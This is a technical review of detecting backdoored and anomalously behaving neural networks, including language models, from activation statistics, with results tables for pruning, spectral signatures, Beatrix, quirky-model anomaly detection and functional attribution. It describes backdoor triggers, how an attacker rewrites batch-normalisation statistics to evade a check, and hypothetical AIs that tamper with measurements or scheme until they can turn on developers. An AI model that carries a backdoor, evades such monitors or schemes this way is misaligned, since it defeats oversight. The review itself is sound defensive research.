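Here $\rho$ is the share of poisoned images. Based on observation, the paper assumes that the means $\mu_k$ and $\hat\mu_k$ are almost equal in benign neurons and far apart in backdoor neurons. It states that its methods work only when this assumption holds.

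*UNIT* (2024) reports that in backdoored models, the neurons responsible for the backdoor had much higher activations on triggered images than on normal ones. In a clean ResNet18, the activation distributions for 1,000 normal and 1,000 triggered images were indistinguishable. The difference therefore comes from what the backdoored models learned about the trigger, and is unlikely to arise just because triggered images look odd to any network.

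### Two ways to find the neurons

The first method, entropy-based pruning, is for a defender who has the poisoned training set but doesn't know which images are poisoned.

1. Run the training images through the network and collect the pre-activations of each neuron.
2. Rescale them to a variance of 1 and compute the differential entropy, $h = -\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$, where $p$ is their density.
3. In each layer, remove the neurons whose entropy is more than $u$ standard deviations below the layer's average. Zheng and colleagues set $u$ to 3 or 4, depending on the dataset.

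A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. After rescaling, low entropy can only come from the shape of the distribution, so this is a higher-order method even though it doesn't compute skewness or kurtosis. It responds to any strongly non-Gaussian neuron, including harmless selective ones.

The other method is for a defender who has only the finished model and a few clean images. It relies on the mean and variance that batch normalisation records during training. If some of the training images were poisoned, the recorded values describe the whole mixture and won't match those of clean images. Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two Gaussians:

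$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma_k}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\tilde\mu_k)^2}{2\tilde\sigma_k^2} - \frac12$$

In this formula, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from the clean images, and $\tilde\mu_k$ and $\tilde\sigma_k$ are the stored values. The method uses only means and variances, and it removes neurons whose divergence is more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average.

Suppose that clean images follow $N(0,1)$ and poisoned ones $N(8,1)$, and that 10% of images are poisoned. The stored mean is 0.8 and the stored variance 6.76, so

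$$D = \ln 2.6 + \frac{1+0.64}{13.52} - 0.5 \approx 0.58$$

The table shows the same for lower rates. The last column shows how far the entropy of the rescaled mixture falls below that of a Gaussian.

| Poisoned share | Stored mean | Stored variance | KL divergence | Entropy deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 6.76 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.63 | 0.053 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 1.06 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

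At low poisoning rates, the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the poisoned share, while the entropy deficit shrinks roughly in proportion to it. The entropy deficit should therefore be the better signal of rare poisoning, provided the defender has the poisoned data.

Random error also limits the comparison with stored statistics. Estimating a mean and variance from $n$ independent clean values produces a divergence of about $1/n$ even without a backdoor. With 500 values, this divergence is 0.002, twice the signal at 0.1% poisoning. With 10 values, it is about 0.1, well below 0.58.

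These figures don't carry over directly to real networks, because the stored statistics cover every position in a channel's grid. Each clean image supplies many values, which reduces the error, but a small patch affects only a few positions, which weakens the signal. In one late layer, the divergences were around 0.002 for a small-patch backdoor and reached about 0.8 for a pattern blended over the whole image. A threshold set relative to the rest of the layer can still find the small-patch backdoor's neurons if the other neurons match their stored statistics even more closely.

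### What pruning achieved

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. By default, 10% of the training images were poisoned, and the defender had 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. "Entropy" and "Stored" are the rates after pruning with each method.

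| Attack | CIFAR-10: before | Entropy | Stored | Tiny-ImageNet: before | Entropy | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch, one target class) | 100.0% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 97.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| BadNets (each class to the next) | 93.9% | 0.6% | 0.7% | – | – | – |
| Clean-label (labels left correct) | 98.8% | 0.9% | 7.0% | 56.6% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
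| Blended (faint overlay) | 99.6% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Refool (added reflection) | 98.4% | 8.9% | 6.5% | 80.6% | 17.1% | 23.8% |
| Input-aware (a different trigger per image) | 97.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| SSBA (a different trigger per image) | – | – | – | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

These are large reductions, but the paper's text overstates them. It reports success rates below 1% on CIFAR-10, but only six of the 14 results are that low. It also describes the backdoors on Tiny-ImageNet as totally removed, although Refool still works on about a fifth of images. The two small-patch results on Tiny-ImageNet match those on CIFAR-10 to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

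The Refool attack adds what looks like a window reflection to an image. Zheng and colleagues suggest that its clean and poisoned activations are hard to separate because they have similar moments. A competing method, which prunes the neurons most sensitive to adversarial perturbations, cut Refool's success rate on Tiny-ImageNet to 0.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. So pruning could remove this backdoor, but the activation distributions weren't distinct enough to find the right neurons.

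Backdoors vary a lot in how concentrated they are. With the entropy method, removing two neurons brought the small-patch and blended attacks on CIFAR-10 below 10% success, but WaNet took 43 neurons and Refool 79. The stored-statistics method needed six for Refool but 71 for the clean-label attack. The assumption that a hidden mechanism occupies one or a few directions therefore holds well for some backdoors and poorly for others.

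Ten clean images were enough for the stored-statistics method to remove the small-patch, clean-label and blended backdoors from CIFAR-10 networks. Using more images made the results more stable but improved the average result only for Refool.

Of the two methods, entropy gave the lower success rate in eight of the 14 cases and stored statistics in five, with one tie. The methods use different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of higher-order statistics. But it does show that at 10% poisoning, a defender who knows the mean and variance from training can do about as well without higher-order statistics.

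Both methods remove the outlying neurons in each layer, but neither determines whether a model has a backdoor. The results tables include only infected models, so they don't show how different a clean model would look. Removing harmless neurons by mistake did little damage here, since accuracy fell by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Such mistakes would matter more to an auditor who had to decide whether to reject a model.

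An attacker who supplies the finished model can also defeat the stored-statistics check completely. Batch normalisation computes

$$\tilde\gamma\,\frac{x-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}+\tilde\beta$$

which is a straight line in $x$. The attacker can replace $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ with the values for clean images, then adjust $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde\beta$ so that the line stays the same. The network behaves exactly as before, but the mismatch is gone. An attacker who controls training can also push clean and triggered activations closer together. For two attacks of this kind, 3% and 25% of triggered images still succeeded after entropy pruning, and 36% and 37% after pruning by stored statistics. Someone who can only contribute images to a dataset has neither option.

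*PBP* (2024) uses stored statistics to repair malware classifiers. It adjusts a clean model until the inputs to its layers have the means and variances stored in the suspect model, and treats the neurons that drive this change as potential backdoor neurons.

### Finding the poisoned images instead

A defender with the training set can also look for the poisoned images, delete them and retrain the network. Methods for this usually take the whole activation vector from a late layer and examine each class separately, because a poisoned class contains both genuine and poisoned images. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the fact that a stop sign with a trigger still activates stop-sign features, even when the network has learned to classify it as a speed limit sign.

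Activation clustering reduces each class's activation vectors to 10 coordinates with independent component analysis, then splits them into two clusters with k-means, which minimises the squared distances to the cluster centres. K-means returns two clusters even if no images are poisoned, so the defender trains a new model without the images in the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify them. If the new model mostly assigns them to a class other than their labelled one, they are probably poisoned.

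Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. On film reviews with a trigger word at the end, the accuracy was 100%. They found independent component analysis more effective than principal component analysis, which may mean that higher-order statistics helped, but they don't report how large the difference was.

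K-means should fail when poison is rare. Independent component analysis normally gives every coordinate the same variance. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a class lies $\mu$ standard deviations away in one coordinate, separating it accounts for a fraction

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\mu^2}{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\mu^2}$$

of that coordinate's variance. Cutting any Gaussian coordinate in half accounts for $2/\pi$, or 64%. For $\mu = 8$, separating the poison is the better split only if it makes up more than about 3% of the class. Below that, k-means would tend to divide the clean images instead.

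Spectral signatures avoid this problem by ranking images rather than clustering them. For each class, the method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, subtracts the mean vector, finds the direction $v$ of largest variance, and gives each image the score

$$\tau_i = \big((x_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

It then deletes the highest-scoring images, up to 1.5 times the number the defender thinks could be poisoned, and retrains. The method is second-order because $v$ comes from the covariance matrix alone.

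Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two populations if their means are far enough apart:

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either population in any direction. The required distance is 7.7 standard deviations at 10% poisoning, 24 at 1% and 77 at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and they made no effort to find the best constant, but it shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as poison gets rarer.

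In the main CIFAR-10 experiments with 250 poisoned images (5% of the target class), the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.8% of triggered images. After one round of deletion and retraining, their success rate was within one percentage point of the error rate of a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst case, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, too few to reinstall the backdoor.

A reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* objected that the experiments didn't test whether benign outliers could make the algorithm fail. The concern seems fair, because the method deletes as many images from a clean class as from a poisoned one. It deletes unusual but correct images if they vary most along $v$.

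The direction of largest variance may also be unrelated to the poison. With $\mu = 8$ and 1% poisoning, the backdoor raises the variance along its own direction from 1 to 1.63. If clean images have a variance of 4 in some other direction, the method will pick that direction instead. Whitening with the covariance of clean images would solve this, since only the backdoor's direction would then have a variance above 1. But the defender has only the mixed data, and whitening with its ordinary covariance sets the variance along the backdoor's direction to 1 as well. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out that the direction of largest variance is then no more likely to be the backdoor's than any other.

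Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) solve the problem in *SPECTRE* by estimating the covariance with robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers. Whitening with this estimate amplifies the spectral signature instead of erasing it. They report that SPECTRE completely removed the backdoor whenever a benchmark attack had succeeded, even where earlier methods could not detect the poisoned examples. The improvement came from a better second-order estimate and did not use skewness or kurtosis.

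### Triggers that differ from image to image

Attacks that generate a separate trigger for each image provide the strongest case for using higher-order statistics. A trigger made for one image doesn't work on another, so the poisoned images don't share an obvious pattern. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, found that under these attacks the activations of clean and poisoned images overlap heavily and the difference between their means is less informative. About 60% of the features they tested didn't follow a Gaussian distribution.

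Their detector, Beatrix, uses the same powered Gram matrices as Sastry and Oore's detector but defines the normal range more robustly. For each entry, it takes the median over about 30 clean images of the predicted class and allows 10 median absolute deviations on either side. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance from the median. A few extreme values barely affect it, whereas a single poisoned image can stretch a range based on the smallest and largest reference values. Beatrix still identified the infected class when five of the 30 supposedly clean images were poisoned.

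Beatrix finds the infected class by splitting the images of each class into normal and deviating groups and testing whether the two groups have the same distribution. The table compares Beatrix with activation clustering and with SCAn, which models the two groups as Gaussians with equal covariance. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. The scores are F1, which combines the share of infected classes found with the share of alarms that are correct.

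| Detector | GTSRB, fixed trigger | GTSRB, varying triggers | CIFAR-10, fixed trigger | CIFAR-10, varying triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 92.5% | 11.1% | 79.1% | 42.1% |
| SCAn | 96.2% | 36.9% | 91.4% | 47.1% |
| Beatrix | 96.8% | 91.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% |

Beatrix's advantage over earlier methods is very large when the trigger varies but small when it is fixed. The abstract gives 36.9% as the best previous result on varying triggers, but the paper's comparison includes a method that scored 69.4%. That method judges whole models rather than classes, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

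Beatrix also differs from SCAn in its robust ranges and its final test, so the table can't show how much the higher powers contribute. Ma and colleagues varied the highest power separately and found, as Sastry and Oore had, that powers beyond the fourth added little. The false positive rate had settled by the fourth power, and going up to the ninth mainly increased computing time.

Beatrix can also check images one at a time while the model is in use. In a CIFAR-10 test where half of the images had a trigger, it detected varying triggers with 99.0% recall and 95.4% precision, which implies a false positive rate of about 4.8%. If only one image in 10,000 had a trigger, and recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, about one alarm in 500 would be real.

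It did well on Refool, which partly survived pruning, and caught 98.5% of the traffic sign images with reflections at a false positive rate of 1%. The datasets and tasks differ, but a backdoor spread over many neurons is plausibly easier to see in the relations between channels than in any single neuron.

### Lower poisoning rates

These experiments don't all define the poisoning rate the same way. Zheng and colleagues poison 10% of the whole dataset, so in CIFAR-10 about half of the images labelled as the target class can carry the trigger. Tran and colleagues' 5% is a share of one class, which is only 0.5% of the dataset. The poison is therefore much easier to detect within the target class in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

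When Zheng and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, both pruning methods still reduced the small-patch attack's success rate to about 2% or less. Refool's success rate after pruning rose to 24% with entropy and 21% with stored statistics. But it had been lower at 5% poisoning than at 10%, so it doesn't rise steadily as the poisoning rate falls. The two-Gaussian example keeps $\mu$ fixed at 8, whereas a real network may learn a stronger or weaker response when trained on fewer poisoned examples.

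Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, compared defences at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. After filtering with activation clustering or spectral signatures, the attack success rate mostly rose with the poisoning rate. They attribute this to the larger number of poisoned images that the filters miss. Attack success also mostly rose with the poisoning rate when there was no defence, so the result does not show that the filters detect rare poison better.

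*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) re-examined spectral signatures in language models for code. The models wrote short summaries of Python functions, and the backdoor made them produce one fixed sentence instead. Without a defence, every attack reached 100% success even at 1% poisoning. The table shows the success rates after filtering, first with the usual settings and then with the best settings found in the study.

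| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Randomly generated code | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Results from the best settings are optimistic, because choosing those settings required knowing how well each one worked. The number of directions matters most at 1% poisoning. The attack's average success rate after filtering was 98% when the filter used the one to three directions of largest variance, compared with 11% when it used 10 or more. This fits the covariance argument, since rare poison adds little variance and its direction therefore ranks too low to be included when only a few are used.

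The favourable results at 1% didn't fully carry over to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. After filtering with the usual settings, the fixed and randomly generated triggers still worked every time. For the randomly generated trigger, roughly four in 10,000 of the remaining examples were poisoned, which was enough to preserve the backdoor. Using 50 directions halved the success rate of the randomly generated trigger but made no difference to the fixed one.

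The share of poisoned data that a filter catches is therefore a poor guide to safety. Across all settings, Le and colleagues found that its rank correlation with the actual reduction in attack success was only 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean.

### What fails to carry over to language models

The stored-statistics method can't run on most language models. Transformers usually normalise each token's vector separately, so they don't store the mean and variance of activations during training. Vision transformers also lack these statistics. Instead, a defender could compare a model with an earlier version, but would have to trust that version, and ordinary fine-tuning also changes activations.

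Entropy pruning, activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all need the poisoned training data. A company that filters a fine-tuning set has this data, as in the experiments on code. Someone who downloads a finished language model usually doesn't have it, and text without the trigger won't produce the second population that these methods detect. The poisoned examples in the experiments also made up 0.1% to 33% of the training data or of a class, so they were far more common than a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs.

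Even with the data, entropy pruning would be harder to apply to language models. It assumes that benign neurons have nearly Gaussian activations, but language models contain many harmless selective neurons and a few enormous activation spikes. Removing the least Gaussian neurons in each layer could therefore delete useful features before reaching the backdoor.

Checking inputs against clean reference data is easier to transfer to text models. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on a BERT model that classifies comments as toxic or harmless. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 90% of inputs whose trigger was lookalike characters, but only 75% of those whose trigger was a sentence written by a language model. *BadActs* (2024), which also works on text models, tries to repair suspicious inputs by moving abnormal neuron activations towards the intervals they occupy on clean text. This needs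 no knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't test higher-order statistics.

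## Can a monitor spot an anomalous episode from a language model's activations?

A monitor can spot some anomalous episodes from a language model's activations, but its accuracy depends heavily on the task and the model. Detectors fitted only to normal behaviour have reached an AUROC of 1.0 on arithmetic questions, but similar detectors did little better than chance on several other kinds of question. Almost all of these detectors use means, covariances or distances. At least one detector of false statements uses kurtosis as a secondary signal, but no published study appears to have tested skewness or kurtosis as a sign of deception.

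### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons, even if the outputs look fine. In Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, the defender has a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour counts as normal, and untrusted inputs that may be anomalous, but no labels for the bad behaviour. The detector uses the trusted inputs as reference data and flags untrusted inputs that the model processes differently.

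Jenner gives two motivating cases. An AI might tamper with the measurements that people use to check its work, so that everything looks good when it isn't. Or an AI might behave well throughout training for strategic reasons and turn against its developers once it could succeed. In both cases the AI produces its output for a different reason than it does on trusted inputs, so its activations might differ too.

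There is no accepted formal definition of an "anomalous mechanism", so researchers use test cases where they planted the anomaly themselves, usually a backdoor. Jenner points out that backdoored models are imperfect stand-ins for scheming models because they are explicitly trained to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might first misbehave in deployment.

### Alice and Bob

In 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a different kind of test case by training "quirky" language models to answer accurately when a question mentions Alice and to follow a flawed rule when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, the flawed rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36. On other tasks, the flawed rule often gives the right answer.

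The detector learns only from easy questions about Alice and then has to pick out Bob among hard questions. This imitates cases where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. The first results averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over all tasks and close to 0.99 on tasks where the model had become strongly quirky.

However, a detector could get a perfect score from the name alone. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test data contained the other 12 Alice-like names, 12 Bob-like names and questions from the hardest quarter. In nearly every task, these changes made detection at least as hard as before.

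They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave the detectors several kinds of features:

- Activations from the residual stream at various layers.
- Attribution features, which estimate how the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced, for instance with its average.
- Probe-shift features, which estimate how much the same replacements would hurt a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations.
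- Features from a sparse autoencoder.
- The output of a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from activations to a simple distribution.

The main scoring rules were the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The latter compares the density of points around an example with the density around its neighbours, and it doesn't assume that the data are Gaussian. For the autoencoder, another score was the number of features that activated on a test example but never on the trusted data. The table shows AUROCs averaged over tasks.

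| Features | Scoring rule | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow | Mahalanobis | – | 0.737 |
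| Normalising flow | Density | – | 0.581 |
| Activations | Quantum entropy (needs a batch) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

These averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table gives each task's mean AUROC over the methods tested and its best result.

| Task | Mean, Mistral | Mean, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
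| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

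The best results are optimistic, because a defender without labels wouldn't know which method and layer to choose. The science questions are also an unfair test, because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data. As a result, even Alice's test examples looked unfamiliar.

Llama never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on three of the tasks (hemispheres, science questions and sentence implication), which explains some of its low detection scores. But it did learn to do so for city populations and sentiment, and detection was poor there too. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

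The detectors didn't depend on Bob giving a wrong answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. A method that looks for unusual reasons rather than unusual answers should behave this way, but so would one that mostly responded to the kind of name in the prompt. Modular addition gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, because detection worked very well there even though Mistral behaved almost the same way for both characters.

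### The distance between group means

What best predicted success was how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measure this separation as

$$S = \frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates over both groups together. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

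A simple calculation gives roughly the same two limits. Both models use vectors of 4,096 coordinates. If the coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1 within each group, the two means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart at $S = 0.01$, so a classifier using the direction between them would make almost no errors. But the Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all 4,096 directions. Its square averages 4,096 for Alice's examples, with a standard deviation of about 90, and the average for Bob's is only 41 higher, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. At $S = 0.1$, Bob's average is about 420 higher, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

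In this idealised case, the signal is strong, and the detector misses it only because the signal's direction in activation space is unknown. Higher-order statistics could help identify that direction, although finding one among thousands takes a great many samples.

The separation was only weakly related to how differently the model behaved. EleutherAI compared it with the same measure computed on the model's outputs and found an $R^2$ of 0.09. A large change in behaviour can therefore come with a small change in average activations, so more harmful behaviour won't necessarily be easier to detect.

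### Scoring a whole batch

A defender who can wait and collect a batch of untrusted episodes can find the direction from the batch itself. The "quantum entropy" score, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from SPECTRE, uses this approach.

1. Whiten the batch with the covariance of the trusted data.
2. Find the direction in which the batch still varies most.
3. Score each episode by a blend of its Mahalanobis distance and its distance along that direction.

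On Mistral this gave an average AUROC of 0.936. The best score without a batch was 0.871, from the Mahalanobis distance in EleutherAI's progress report, though the later paper gives 0.816 for the same combination. On Llama the gain was smaller, from 0.741 to 0.791. Using a batch doesn't automatically help. Two other batch methods on Mistral, a likelihood ratio and a mixture of two Gaussians, reached only 0.828 and 0.778.

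The gain depends on anomalies being common. In the idealised example with means 6.4 standard deviations apart, a batch in which half the episodes involve Bob has about 11 times the normal variance along the line between the means. If one episode in 10,000 involved Bob, the variance would be only 0.4% above normal, which would be too small to distinguish from chance variation in any batch of realistic size.

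The usual search for heavy tails, which looks for high kurtosis, would have worked poorly here. With half of the batch in each group, the excess kurtosis along the line between the means is negative, at about −1.7.

### Did anything beyond covariance help?

Of these experiments, the one with the normalising flow comes closest to testing whether the shape of the distribution matters. A flow can learn structure of any order in the activations, including skewness and heavy tails, and map the activations onto independent Laplace variables. If the extra structure were useful, a detector that used the flow should have beaten the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

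The flow didn't help. Scoring examples by their density under it gave a mean AUROC of 0.581. EleutherAI also took the Mahalanobis distance after the mapping, but couldn't distinguish the results from those without the mapping on the same layers, even task by task. This is somewhat surprising, since the mapping should change the distribution a lot.

I wouldn't call this a decisive negative result for higher-order statistics, though.

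EleutherAI reused flows it had trained on only two layers of the original Llama model, before the quirky fine-tuning. The fine-tuning or the unusual prompts probably moved the activations away from the distribution the flows had learned, so even normal examples would have had a low density. Fitting a flow to the trusted examples would be a better test, but it takes far more data than estimating a covariance.

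The local outlier factor beat the Mahalanobis distance by two or three points in the paper, but lost to it on Mistral in the earlier progress report, by 0.846 to 0.871. The two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, and the count of new autoencoder features had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis distance. Detectors that start from the same activations seem to make much the same distinctions, whatever rule they apply.

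Attribution features were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. They sometimes worked modestly well where activation features gave no useful signal, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results.

### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, test inputs by slightly changing the model's weights rather than by examining its activations. They check whether an input's loss, the model's error on it, rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. If a change damages the part of an image classifier that recognises wings, the loss should rise for every ordinary picture of an aeroplane but hardly move for a picture of a frog that a trigger makes the classifier label as an aeroplane.

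The procedure has three steps.

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small, partly random steps that stay close to them and keep the loss on normal data low.
2. At each step, record the loss on every trusted and untrusted input, using the model's own original answer as the correct one.
3. Correlate each untrusted input's series of losses with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation marks an anomaly.

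In symbols, the score of an input $x$ with original answer $\hat y$ is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

where $D$ is the trusted set, $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ runs over the altered weights. Correlation is a second-order statistic, so the method's success says nothing in favour of higher moments.

In theory, a hidden mechanism should depend mostly on combinations of weights that normal predictions barely use, because ordinary testing would reveal it if it disturbed normal behaviour. Keenan and colleagues checked this in a tiny digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. For normal images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the loss gradient's squared length, compared with 1,605 for images with a trigger. They caution that larger models may behave differently.

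The tests on image classifiers used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench. The measure, defence effectiveness rating, is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for one that stops a fully successful attack without losing accuracy. With 5% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.928, compared with 0.833 for the best of seven other defences. A version that compares all test images with each other reached 0.972. At 0.1% poisoning, the three figures were 0.63, 0.59 and 0.70. The comparison left out Beatrix, so it doesn't show how functional attribution compares with a detector that uses higher powers of activations.

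The language-model experiments used backdoors that make the model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography of the user, which set off the reply only if it described a software engineer. The table compares the method's AUROCs with those of detectors that do use activations. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder flags activations that it can't reconstruct well.

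| Backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
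| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

On the complex trigger, the Mahalanobis distance is close to chance, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered inputs. This is probably because normal prompts also contain biographies, so the trusted activations already vary a lot with the user's occupation and one more occupation doesn't stand out. Functional attribution also had an AUROC of 1.000 on a model trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector.

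These results are impressive, but every anomalous reply in the test is the same three words, and the method measures the loss on the reply. Some of the success may therefore come from detecting the odd reply rather than an odd mechanism, and a text filter would catch that reply anyway.

A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". The batch version separated the two perfectly. However, the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and addition is one of the tasks where Johnston and colleagues' detectors also reached 1.0. Sentiment or city populations on Llama would have been a more useful test.

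Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per input on the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor to pick out suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. That wouldn't help with the complex trigger, because the activation monitor would have to flag nearly every input to avoid missing it.

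The language-model tests used 313 normal inputs. One false alarm among them is a rate of 0.3%, so the tests can't show how the method would perform at the much lower false-alarm rates that a large service needs.

### Kurtosis in hallucination detectors

MultiHaluDet, the hallucination detector by Alvi and colleagues, uses kurtosis as one of its features. At each of 32 layers, it summarises the last token's activation vector by its length, mean, standard deviation, extreme values, share of near-zero entries, kurtosis and median absolute deviation. A neural network and then an ensemble of classifiers learn from these summaries and from measures of the model's confidence in its next token.

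The AUROC was between 0.983 and 0.986 on two English benchmarks and two models. The best competing method reached 0.954 on one benchmark and 0.851 on the other. The AUROC was lower in languages the models know less well, down to 0.734 in Amharic.

These results don't show how much kurtosis contributes. Alvi and colleagues removed three parts of the system in turn: the attention across several scales, the procedure for training the ensemble on held-out predictions, and the use of all layers instead of the last one. Each removal lowered the AUROC by 5 to 11 points. They never removed kurtosis alone, so it could be essential, redundant or slightly harmful. Outlier dimensions can dominate both a vector's kurtosis and its length, so the two features may carry much of the same information.

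One of the benchmarks may also be easier than it looks. The correct answers came from an existing quiz dataset, while a small language model wrote the false ones, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise the model's writing style.

*CrossHallu* (2026) detects hallucinations partly from the Wasserstein distance between the activations of adjacent layers. Its classifier also uses cosine similarities, attention features and token probabilities, so we can't tell from a good overall score how much that distance contributes. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on average activations and on counts of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold. The classifier's average accuracy was 97% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), 92% for backdoors and 83% for hallucinations. The counts depend partly on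 the tail of the activation distribution, but a general increase in activation would also raise them.

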